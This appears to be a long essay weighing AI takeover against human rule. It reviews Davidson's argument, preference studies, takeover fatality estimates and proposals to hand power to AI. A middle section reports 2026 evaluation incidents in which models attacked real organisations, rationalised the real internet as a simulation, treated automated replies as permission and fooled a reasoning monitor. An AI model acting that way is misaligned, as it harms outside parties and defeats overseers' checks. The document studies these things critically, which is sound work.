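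Davidson gives some reasons to think that seizing power is weaker evidence of bad character in an AI than in a person. Accepting correction may be unnatural for a capable mind, as some theorists argue, so training might make an AI kind without making it accept correction. In people, the wish to dominate seems more closely tied to bad character. Davidson expects a person who seized control of the world to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. However, the same company trains an AI's values and its restraint at the same time and with similar methods, so a mistake that ruins one could easily ruin the other.

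Several commenters thought the answer depends on how hard alignment is. They could accept Davidson's conclusion if alignment is easy. But if it is hard, a capable AI will only pretend to have good goals in training, and its real goals will be close to random. In the model, the AIs' mean is then already so low that selecting the ones that take over makes little difference.

Another commenter argued that alignment work changes the outcome only where people barely succeed or barely fail, and that an AI they barely failed to align would probably keep some human values. That would make A higher than average in the worlds where the work matters, unless the AI were one of the near misses that cause suffering.

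### Cruel rulers and indifferent ones

The share of people who would try to seize the world might be much smaller than 16%. If only the least restrained person in a thousand would try, the average in the model falls from −1.2 to −2.7.

Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AIs to do deliberate evil, out of sadism or a desire for revenge. An AI with alien goals would have no reason to act on either motive. One commenter adds envy, religious dogma and the wish to keep others in their place to the list of human motives, and notes that an AI is unlikely to make people suffer as a means to an end, because doing so doesn't help with most goals. Davidson does allow that ruthless people often do harm to get ahead. Someone who already ruled the world and had everything they wanted would have less reason to do so.

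Another commenter expects power-hungry people to care intensely about what happens around them and hardly at all about other galaxies, so life near a cruel dictator would be bad, but most of the universe might be pretty good. The reply was that such a ruler would send out machines to collect all the matter within reach and store its energy, in order to live as long as physics allows, which would leave no galaxies for anybody else. In the long run, this disagreement matters more than how the ruler treats the people nearby, because almost all the resources are far away.

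A single score for "values" doesn't distinguish cruelty from indifference. Suppose a vengeful ruler's future would contain 20 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and an indifferent AI's would contain 1 unit of happiness and 0.5 of suffering. The ruler's future is better unless a unit of suffering counts for more than about 13 units of happiness.

Commenters who preferred a human ruler often said that human rule would be easier to recover from. People die and change their minds, and most of what they want beyond physical comfort involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants to be feared needs people to fear them. Others replied that a dictator with superintelligent advisers could become immortal, ask the advisers how to make the regime permanent, and replace human company with AI companions who were funnier and more attractive than any human. Every ruler so far has needed other people's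 help, which is partly why past conquerors spared some people.

Davidson gives a lot of weight to competence. Any AI able to seize the world would be extremely capable, so he expects it to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, such as mishandling threats from rivals or inventions that could destroy civilisation. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. The AI therefore has an advantage only over rulers who ignore such advice, and that advantage is good only if the AI's goals are, since avoiding mistakes would otherwise just help it pursue a worthless goal such as making paperclips.

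### Training for results

Davidson is least sure of his optimism when he considers how training is changing. The assistants he admired got their manners from training that rewarded pleasant, helpful answers. He expected later systems to get most of their training on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing software, playing games and doing AI research. That kind of training rewards steady progress, careful use of resources, and doing only what the task requires. An AI with only these drives might use the universe for something almost worthless.

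He expects some kindness to survive, so such an AI would waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value. How much kindness survives might depend on the AI's job. An AI counsellor would get plenty of training in kindness, while an AI that ran a warehouse might get very little. Davidson suggests training programming agents in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes checking how the agents treat them.

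In the model, this change in training lowers the AIs' mean. With the correlations at 0.8 and 0.3, AIs that seize power score higher on average than people who do only while the mean for all AIs is above about −0.3. If that mean drops from 0.5 to −0.5, the average AI that seizes power scores about −1.4, compared with −1.2 for the average person who does.

### What models say they prefer

Giving models and people the same moral choices is one way to test Davidson's premise. A commenter who looked at simulated tests of altruism and cooperation guessed that Anthropic's Claude was probably more generous than the median Western person, and that most other models were about the same or a bit worse. But the models had no money to lose and couldn't have spent any they won.

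Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer across a much wider range of situations. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions to allow for answers that depended on wording or chance.

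They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², chosen so that this formula fitted the model's choices as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

For example, if x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means the answers reflect one underlying ranking.

Larger models fitted better and were less likely to contradict themselves by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would do this for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did it less than 1% of the time.

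A model's preferences can be consistent without being good. Mazeika and colleagues report that, despite being trained to be harmless, some models valued themselves above humans and some had preferences hostile to particular individuals. This counts against Davidson's claim that the values of AI systems in early 2025 were "great". Training could change a model's preferences, though. When the researchers trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations it had not seen in training.

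All of this depends on what models say when someone makes them choose. A model could rank its own survival above a stranger's and never act on that ranking. By late 2026, researchers also had clear evidence that a model can give impeccable answers and still behave badly.

### What models do when a task gets hard

Developers and governments measure AI models' hacking skills by asking them to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. In 2026, some models went beyond these exercises and attacked real organisations. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had also turned off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in these tests.

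The assessment identifies two faults. One is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even if doing so might cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

Both were worst in Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers showed the evidence the model had seen, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of it. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

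A line stating explicitly that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the rules stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

The other incidents were less worrying. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. It always stopped in replays with a firm message that access was prohibited. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the software prevented it. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had goals beyond the task.

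In tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

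Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own progress to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The more pieces they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked frequently in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

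The same researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic had run a similar test that counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving someone.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic's test) | Attempted to deliver malicious code (AISI's test) |
|---|---|---|
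| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |

The rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in almost a third of Anthropic's runs but delivered malicious code in only 1% of AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm. It also used an automated examiner that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so its figures don't measure how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

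The rates also vary a great deal between models, even from the same company. Mythos 5.1, a newer version of Mythos 5, had a rate 200 times lower in AISI's test. This somewhat supports giving AIs a wide spread in the selection model, although the tests measure restraint rather than values.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did this much more often. They may have behaved better because they had worked out what the researchers were looking for. GPT-6 Astra may instead have attacked more readily than it would have in the real world, since it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

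GPT-6 Astra also showed a kind of convenient reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

Models misbehaved less often in other UK AISI tests, which checked whether they would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI warned that these tests cover few kinds of misconduct and that models are getting better at recognising the tests.

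### From a hacking exercise to ruling the world

These results weaken the case for thinking that AIs are nicer than people. Davidson relied partly on how AI systems come across, but Mythos 5 could recognise that an attack would hurt someone and carry it out anyway. People do this too. A model's moral opinions, like a person's, are therefore a poor predictor of what it will do when it is strongly driven to finish a task.

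Davidson also expected developers to catch bad behaviour by reading an AI's reasoning. Anthropic tested this with a monitor that reads the reasoning and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the reasoning's references to a simulation as evidence that nobody was in danger. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

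Davidson's distinction between restraint and values holds up better. The models crossed serious boundaries without any sign of cruelty or secret ambition, so an AI's restraint can fail without its values being malicious. But a drive to complete tasks seems to have motivated them, and he feared that this drive would leave the future nearly worthless. In the selection model, the incidents are a reason both to keep the correlation for AIs low and to lower their mean, which have opposite effects on the result.

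Training can still change this. Anthropic measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning even in a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic did not find out why Mythos 5 was so prone to it.

Good behaviour is even weaker evidence of what an AI would do with unchecked power. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have good goals or to be pretending to have them, and that 99% of the sincere AIs and 95% of the pretenders would pass some test. Passing would raise the chance that the AI is sincere from 50% to only 51%, while failing would lower it to about 17%. Even so, the AIs that failed in 2026 don't look like pretenders, because an AI with a secret long-term plan would have good reason not to attack strangers in front of its testers.

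Commenters on Davidson's essay argued about whether "pretending" is the right word for Claude's niceness. One said that the niceness is a role produced by training and instructions, and that the system behind the role might have quite different goals. Another asked what it could mean to be separate from a role that one plays in every relevant situation. But no AI has yet been in the most relevant situation, that of having just taken over the world. It would be very unlike anything in training, and good behaviour might not carry over to it. Researchers could try to convince a model that it had taken control and see what it did, but the newest models often detect when they are being tested.

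The evidence about people has a similar gap, because no ruler has ever had total power. These studies also didn't test people on the same impossible hacking exercise with no prospect of punishment, so they can't show whether the models behaved worse than people would have.

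## What is lost with human control, however the long run turns out?

Suppose H and A are equal, so that a takeover does not change the value of the long-run future. The takeover could still kill billions of people, and the survivors would live under rulers they had not chosen.

### How many people would die?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people alive will die in expectation, with a 25% chance that everyone will. If he is right, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point saves about 40 million of today's eight billion people in expectation (0.01 × 0.5 × 8 billion), whatever the value of H. His deaths include cases where an AI changes someone so much without their informed consent that they become a very different person.

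He considers three causes. AIs might kill people to make a takeover easier or to hold on to power afterwards, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Once in power, AIs might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart as they built up their industry, without wishing anyone harm. Or training might leave them with strange preferences about humans that they could satisfy only by killing or remaking people.

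| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Together the three causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

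### Would AIs spare people because it is cheap?

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. But moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very weak motive might therefore be enough for them to save people. They might care about people slightly, or expect a reward from aliens or distant civilisations that do.

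He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%, and the chance that a weak motive would not be enough at about 20%. That gives people a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) of surviving the expansion, which he raises to about 75% because some AIs might care a lot or not want to expand quickly. A weak motive could fail if the AIs were impatient, if they were racing one another and could not risk stopping, or if they never acted on such a minor priority.

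One commenter thinks the default is the opposite. Even a billionth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is 20 galaxies. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI could prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, but still prefer a few more galaxies of whatever it wanted most.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent respects the wishes of whoever already exists and will give up a little to do so. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He thinks ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to give AIs this kind of caring to some degree. His critics reply that he is generalising from humans, and that such caring is so specific that training is unlikely to produce it by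 accident.

Rescue by trade has a similar problem, because whoever traded for our survival might not want what we want. Another commenter suggests that they might prefer to keep frozen copies of us, or to put us in a pleasant zoo, and might respect our wishes about as much as we respect those of trees.

Greenblatt and commenters also disagree about how deadly the takeover itself would be. Greenblatt sees some reason for hope in the fact that human coups often kill few people. Commenters answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots would have no use for one and could use an engineered virus to kill humans, its only intelligent opponents. Greenblatt thinks that an AI able to build up power gradually would gain little from mass killing, which might provoke a stronger response.

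His estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people later rose from about 25% to 35%, though he doesn't think the exact figures should change what most people do. He also says that if humans, after reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, this would be evidence against both kindness from AIs and rescue by trade. So pessimism about human kindness can raise the number of deaths a person should expect from a takeover.

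### Whose interests count?

The value of preventing those deaths depends on what a person is trying to protect. In a 2024 essay, Barnett argued that an AI-led future might be as good as a human-led one, and distinguished three moral perspectives.

| What matters | How bad is a takeover? | Is it worth delaying AI to prevent one? |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing, whoever has it | Unclear, since AIs may use the future as well as people would | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
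| The survival of the human species | Terrible if it causes extinction | Yes, if the risk is more than negligible |
| People alive now | Terrible if it kills them | Probably not, if the risk is below about one in three |

Someone who holds the first view counts the deaths of people now alive. But eight billion lives contain very little wellbeing compared with what those galaxies could hold, so even a very small difference between H and A would outweigh those deaths. The deaths would decide the matter only if H and A were almost exactly equal.

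The second and third views differ on how bad a takeover would be if it killed most people but not all. If 80 million people survive out of eight billion, the species can recover, but 99% of the people alive have died. The views also differ on how much delay is justified to reduce the risk of extinction. Barnett points out that someone devoted to the species would put off a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions of people die, to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. He rejects that view as speciesist and says that extinction would not be far worse than what people already face, the death of everyone now alive over several decades.

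Anyone who holds the third view has to consider what people would lose by waiting, because useful AI might make them much richer and lengthen their lives. Suppose it would raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. Counting only years of life, a one-in-three chance of immediate death would be just worth accepting, since two-thirds of 60 is 40. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people might accept that much risk for greater wealth alone, if wealth keeps adding to their wellbeing. If the benefit of wealth levels off quickly, they should be far more cautious, unless AI also lengthens their lives.

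However, the usual alternative to building AI now is building it later rather than never. If about 60 million people die each year, a one-year delay would deprive at most 0.75% of the population of the chance to be saved by AI. On Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill half of everyone, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of takeover by more than 1.5 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of having AI sooner. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could help people now alive if it made AI much safer, but doubts that it would.

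### Consent and self-government

A takeover could also wrong people without killing anyone or making the future worse. A burglar who moved into a house and ran it better than the owners did would still have wronged them. Similarly, AIs that seize power do so without the consent of the people they will govern. The objection is to how they get power, not to their having it. If AIs with humanlike minds earned most of the world's wealth through lawful trade, people might end up with just as little influence, but nobody would have taken it from them by force.

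People can be unfree even under a kind ruler. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues for applying "republican" liberty to AI, meaning freedom from power that nobody can hold to account. It contrasts this with negative liberty, the absence of interference, and positive liberty, mastery of oneself. A slave whose master never interferes has negative liberty but not republican liberty, because the master could start interfering at any time. If a superintelligence cared for people as a good owner cares for a pet, they would still be subject to the domination that Bales describes.

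Sean Donahue gives another reason in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*. He argues that even if the common objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, don't apply to AI, such rule would deny peoples the chance to achieve something moral together. For example, citizens who abolished factory farming after decades of argument could take credit for it, which they couldn't do if their AI rulers had banned it, even though the animals would be just as well off.

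*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* includes the opposing view that legal rules are a second-best solution. We bind governments with fixed rules because we can't trust them, and the rules sometimes give bad results, so it might be better to let a benevolent superintelligence do whatever is best in each case. This seriously challenges anyone who values self-government only for its results. But it assumes that the ruler is benevolent, and people would have little reason to believe that about a misaligned AI that had just seized power.

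Pope Leo XIV defended human control in a speech on 30 October 2026, saying that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). He was calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, not discussing AI takeover. His concern was responsibility, and Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* reports his warning that giving AI systems rights could leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". This argument requires only that somebody can answer for a decision, so it applies even if machines make better decisions than people.

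### Loyalty to one's own kind

Some people would resist AI rule simply because they are human. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attitude in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reconstructs the argument. Williams thinks nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He holds that human beings matter more *to us*, and that "it's a human being" can be a reason for helping someone without any further reason behind it.

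Critics usually say that what matters is a capacity such as reason or the ability to suffer, whichever species has it. Williams asks why those capacities matter. If they matter because we care about them, then being human matters too, because we also care about that. A critic who says the capacities are simply better is relying on the universe's approval again.

Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that removing us, or at least our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, would improve the world. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compares siding with humanity to defending one's culture against a group that wants to absorb it, though he knows that people have used such loyalties to excuse lies and violence.

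The philosopher Peter Singer replies that this is a tribal instinct, and that the courageous answer is "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks we should accept the removal of our species if a fair and well-informed judge found it was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Another critic, Julian Savulescu, says species membership is as arbitrary as race or sex, since it depends only on genes or the ability to interbreed. Grau answers that Williams has in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics. If we discovered that half of our neighbours were made of silicon, we would probably still think of them as human.

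In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, McMahan accepts that special ties can matter but limits what they justify. He thinks a parent has a much stronger reason to help their own child than to help a stranger, but that their reason not to kill the stranger is almost as strong as their reason not to kill their child. He also thinks sharing a species is a weak tie, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent. If he is right, loyalty to humanity might justify helping people first, but it wouldn't justify tormenting digital minds to keep people in charge.

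In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) imagine a burning building from which we can save either a human or a kind, intelligent alien. If the human is unconscious and will never wake, they think we must save the alien. If the human is a fully conscious person, they think we may perhaps save the human, because humans share a history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. They conclude that partiality to humanity gives only weak reasons, and they allow that it may be mere prejudice.

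When H and A are equal, even a weak reason to value human control is enough to prefer a human-led future. Suppose loyalty makes human control worth an extra 0.02 to someone, on the scale used for H and A. They will still prefer a human-led future if A is 0.01 higher than H, but not if A is 0.1 higher.

### Does thinking badly of people weaken these reasons?

People would still have a right to life even if AI would do a better job than humanity. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes the temptation to conclude that humanity has done a poor job and that AI should take the lead, but a poor record doesn't remove that right. A doctor may not kill a selfish patient, and a court doesn't take away an inheritance because the heir will waste it.

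People who threaten others can lose some of their own protection against harm. A pessimist who expects humans to mistreat billions of digital minds might see a takeover as a defence of the victims. Defending them could justify stopping the people responsible with no more force than necessary, but not a takeover that killed half of humanity, including children, for what other people might do later.

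Pessimism weakens humanity's claim to rule others more than its claim to govern itself, because a right to govern oneself doesn't include a right to govern others. Someone who thinks people treat animals terribly can deny that humans are entitled to control animals or digital minds. It also isn't obvious that humans have a claim to distant, uninhabited galaxies. In Bales's scenario of a galaxy run by AIs, people on Earth would keep their lives and perhaps their local self-government, so their remaining complaint would mostly be about losing influence over everything else.

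If people have already lost control to competition or to institutions that no longer need them, an AI takeover would also destroy less self-government. That kind of pessimism weakens the objection to being ruled by AI, but not the objection to being killed by it.

A person can have a very low opinion of humanity and still be loyal to it. Williams thought there were "many things to loathe about human beings" but did not count their sense of identity as a species among them. Pugh and colleagues discuss a similar view held by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wanted to preserve valuable things that already exist even when something better could replace them. He wouldn't have used genetics to remove all our bad traits, partly because those traits belong to the particular creatures we cherish. But Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement. A pessimist who thought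 AIs would do far better than people could therefore share his attachment to humanity and still think the improvement outweighed it.

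## If we doubt ourselves, should we hand power to AI on purpose?

Someone who expects people to waste the future may wonder whether AI should run it instead. A takeover is a poor way to do that, because it puts in charge whichever AI was able and willing to seize power, and nobody chose that AI for its values. In a handover, people deliberately give major decisions to an AI, so they can choose which one and test it first.

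G is the expected value of the future if people hand power to an AI with good values, which Christiano would call a good successor. If G is 0.5, the value without a handover (H) is 0.1, and the value after an AI takeover (A) is 0.05, then a good handover would gain 0.4 and a takeover would lose 0.05. A pessimist with these numbers can hope for a good handover and still work to prevent a takeover.

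The writer Scott Alexander makes a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He rejects successionism but finds "handoverism" plausible, the view that people should put their own interests first but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well. He sees the state as a service provider, so if robot legislators supplied order and coordination better than human ones, he would automate the job as readily as rubbish collection. He also fears what human leaders could do once AI had replaced workers and soldiers, because a dictator would then have to defeat the defenders of democracy only once.

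### The case for morally reflective AIs

The most direct argument for handover comes from Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He wants people to give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. He sorts futures into three kinds:

- In an optimal world, whoever is in charge uses resources according to the right values. (Readers who doubt that there are objective moral truths should take this to mean their own values.)
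- In a compromise world, resources serve a compromise among reasonable moral views.
- In an unguided world, nobody optimises for any moral view or compromise, much as now.

He guesses that a compromise world is worth less than 10% as much as an optimal one, and that an unguided world, which he expects if people don't hand over power, is worth less than 10% as much as a compromise. If the optimal world is worth 1, the unguided one is therefore worth less than 0.01. He thinks a handover done correctly would probably lead to the optimal world if there are objective moral truths, and to the compromise world if there aren't. For someone who thinks these are equally likely, a successful handover is worth up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

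A compromise falls short of the optimum because moral theories can clash so badly. On "critical-level" views, unlike total utilitarianism, an extra happy life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. If the most efficient way to produce wellbeing is to create enormous numbers of barely happy lives, the total utilitarian's ideal could be worse than nothing on a critical-level view. The critical-level ideal might achieve only about 1% of the possible value by total utilitarian standards.

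In a compromise world, the AI would act as though a parliament of moral theories were in charge, with seats divided according to what people would believe after ideal reflection. It might fill distant space with digital minds that are well off on every theory of wellbeing. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to imagine an unguided world doing this, since few people today try to find out what would be best. Greenblatt defended human control on much the same premise, that good lives are more likely when someone aims at them, because he expects people to do so more often than AIs that have seized power. The premise supports control by whoever would aim at good lives, but it isn't enough on its own to show whether that would be people or a chosen AI.

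These guesses also depend on a fussy moral view. If an ordinary, happy civilisation would already be worth 0.8, even a perfect successor could add only 0.2.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to make better decisions than people for three reasons. The first is virtue. Evolution did not select for goodness in people, but developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty in AIs. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, and says he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. The second is intelligence, which will be needed to divide up space without wasting it on competition and to prevent small groups from threatening whole civilisations. The third is speed, since technology may soon change too fast for human decision-makers.

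The claim about virtue is less convincing now than when the essay came out in June 2026, because Anthropic and UK AISI have since published their studies of models that attacked real people and organisations. The argument about speed supports a narrower conclusion, because a government can let a machine intercept missiles without letting it decide what the country should defend.

### Six conditions

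Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to hand over to today's models. He lists six things to look for first:

- **Alignment:** There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They might have behaved well in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or researchers might have examined their motives from the inside.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** They want to find the moral truth and sometimes hold views that people don't. Professional philosophers could compare them with the best human philosophers.
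- **No lock-in:** They remain willing to revise their values.
- **Coherence:** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says isn't true of current models.
- **Intelligence:** They are far better than people at the decisions they take over.
- **Testing:** They have done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. There should also be a period in which people make the biggest decisions after consulting AI.

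A handover that met these conditions might still be gradual. One of his preferred routes is to give digital minds economic and political rights, and they might eventually outnumber human voters. This differs from gradual disempowerment mainly in who ends up in charge, because he wants morally scrupulous AIs rather than ones that maximise profit.

### Would better reasoning make an AI better?

An AI could work out the correct moral theory and not care about it. Bentham's Bulldog says that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely do much about it. He uses this to argue that AI advisers wouldn't be enough, because people would ignore unwelcome advice. But it also shows that a mind can reach a moral conclusion without being moved by it.

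AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes a being that makes moral judgements as one that can step back from its own motivations, ask whether to act on them, and let the answer shape what it wants. An AI could write excellent philosophy without doing any of this. In UK AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm a real person and attacked anyway.

Bentham's Bulldog relies on training and testing to close this gap, rather than on intelligence alone. His podcast discussion of the essay with Moorhouse covered why smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values, according to Forethought's summary. Trainers can reward a good argument because they can read it, but they have to infer the motive behind it from behaviour.

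Even the arguments are hard to grade. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that nobody can generally verify the answers to philosophical questions, and calls success "reasonably likely, though not guaranteed". One reader of the original essay posted an AI-generated critique arguing that philosophers who can't agree about population ethics can't write a test for it, because they don't know the right answers. AIs might help by designing tests for one another, but Moorhouse doubts that such self-evaluation works well enough. The podcast also covered the danger that trainers will reject moral conclusions that look weird to them. That would leave the AI with mediocre values much like ours, and remove the main reason for handing power to it.

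Another reader, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, asked why an AI aligned with human values would be willing or able to adopt a different morality. The reader suggested that discovering our values were wrong would make the AI misaligned and give it a reason to take control without our consent. The alignment condition partly answers this, since it requires only that an AI have no hidden schemes. An honest AI could change its mind and tell us. But people would then have to judge whether a good argument had persuaded it or its values had drifted, since both the AI that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for and the one he fears would tell their makers that they were wrong.

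The less people expect from themselves, the less sure they need to be that an AI is sincere before handing it power. Suppose handing over is worth 0.5 if the AI is sincere and 0.05, the same as a takeover, if it is pretending. Someone who puts H at 0.1 should prefer handing over to never doing so if the chance that the AI is sincere is above 11%, while someone who puts H at 0.4 would need a chance above 78%. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that an unguided world is worth 0.01 and an optimal one 1. On those guesses, a chance of just over 1% would be enough even if failure produced nothing of value. Pessimism about people therefore supports handing over power, and could support doing so recklessly.

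### Lost votes and strange values

One objection to handing power to AI is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in charge would deny a say to far more beings than it would protect. He cites Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, though he warns against taking the figure literally. He argues that if AIs are more likely than people to consider those minds' interests, giving AIs power would benefit at least billions of digital minds for every human who lost influence.

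He also suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care much more about what happens near Earth, so they might give up little that they value. He finds it plausible that democracy is good only for its results, since we don't let children vote, and we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer which treatments to develop. Anyone who thinks people have a right to consent to their rulers will reject this view of democracy, but could accept the compromise if people agreed to it freely.

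Giving digital minds the vote creates a more practical problem. A reader pointed out that states and companies can rewrite an AI's mind, which they can't do to a human citizen. A company could create millions of loyal voters and capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under a company's control wouldn't be virtuous, so he wouldn't favour handing power to them. The reader replied that the company could make them virtuous until they had the vote, and change them afterwards. The six conditions don't prevent this, because they describe the AI and not the people who can edit it.

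The essay proposes two safeguards against power grabs. Governments could ban powerful AIs that serve one group's narrow interests, or they could require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before it went ahead. The second helps only if the models would make different mistakes. According to the AI-generated critique, models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

Another worry is that reflective AIs would pursue something people find repellent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, unless somebody locks them in. He thinks locking in today's values would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. If change is inevitable, he would rather it were directed by moral reflection than by competition. This is a fair reply to someone who hopes the future will keep present values exactly. But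 Shah's reply to Barnett, that people's values may stay closer to ours than an AI's would, applies here too.

He adds that if we would want something after ideal reflection, we have a reason to pursue it now. A person about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to stop, even if they don't know about the poison. The AI-generated critique replies that learning about the poison changes only the person's plan, since they already wanted to stay alive. But moral reflection might change what a person ultimately wants, and it is less obvious that they have a reason to act on wants they don't yet have.

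### Hand over later, if at all

Even someone who hopes for AI rule should arguably protect human control, because doing so keeps both options open. People can hand over control later, but they can't get it back after a takeover.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends keeping options open by delaying decisions that could commit civilisation to one path. It names the rights of AIs and the use of space as matters that people aren't yet wise enough to settle. New laws and institutions could also expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later.

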